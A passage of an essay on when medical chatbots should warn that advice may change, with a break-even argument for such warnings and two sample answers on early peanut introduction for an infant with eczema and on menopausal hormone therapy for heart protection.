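The benefit of warning users that advice may change depends on how often it does. Suppose a warning slightly reduces every user's trust but preserves a larger amount of trust if the advice is later revised. For a recommendation with a 3.8% chance of being downgraded or reversed, the amount preserved would have to be about 26 times the amount lost for the warning to break even. With a 25% chance, four times would be enough. Nobody has measured these amounts for chatbots, but the comparison suggests that developers should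 reserve prominent warnings for advice that is unusually likely to change.

Whether a chatbot should mention an upcoming trial result also depends on what the user plans to do. Someone deciding whether to take a painkiller tonight doesn't much need to know that a trial will report in 2028. But if the user is starting a medicine she expects to take for ten years, or could easily postpone an operation until the results are out, the chatbot should mention the trial even if the current advice is probably right.

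### Two sample answers

The first answer is for a parent who asks whether to wait before giving peanut to their five-month-old daughter, who has severe eczema and no sign of a peanut allergy.

> I wouldn't wait to introduce peanut. I'd ask her doctor this week whether her severe eczema means she needs an allergy test first, then start soon after that if the doctor agrees. US guidelines have recommended this for babies like her since January 2017, from as early as four to six months. The evidence is strong. In a randomized trial of 640 high-risk babies, about 3% of those who ate peanut regularly were allergic to it at age five, compared with 17% of those who avoided it. The advice on who needs testing could change, but the advice to start early is unlikely to change unless large new trials find very different results. I'd use thinned smooth peanut butter, never whole nuts.

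The second is for a healthy woman of 52 who is two years past menopause, has no troublesome symptoms, and asks whether she should take hormones to protect her heart.

> I wouldn't recommend hormones for that reason alone. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against taking them to prevent chronic disease in 2022. The evidence is good for women in their sixties but weak for women your age. In the main trials, women less than ten years past menopause who took hormones had somewhat less heart disease, but the difference could easily have been chance. A large trial in women who start in their early fifties could change this advice. Early in 2026 the US drug regulator began removing heart disease from the boxed warning on these medicines, but that isn't evidence that they protect the heart. If hot flushes start to bother you, it would be worth asking again, because the case for treatment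 would be much stronger.

Both answers start with a recommendation. The chatbot tells the woman that her advice is less secure than the parent's and what sort of study would change it, but it does not suggest taking hormones in case the experts change their minds. If she asks how likely they are to do so, the chatbot can give her a rough percentage and explain where it came from.

A chatbot that can search should also check for newer guidance before giving either answer, and add the date it checked. The user can see from the 2017 and 2022 dates how old the recommendations are, but not whether anyone has replaced them since. If the chatbot has no search tool, it should give a specific warning about its cutoff, like the one suggested for the safety officer who asked about lead.
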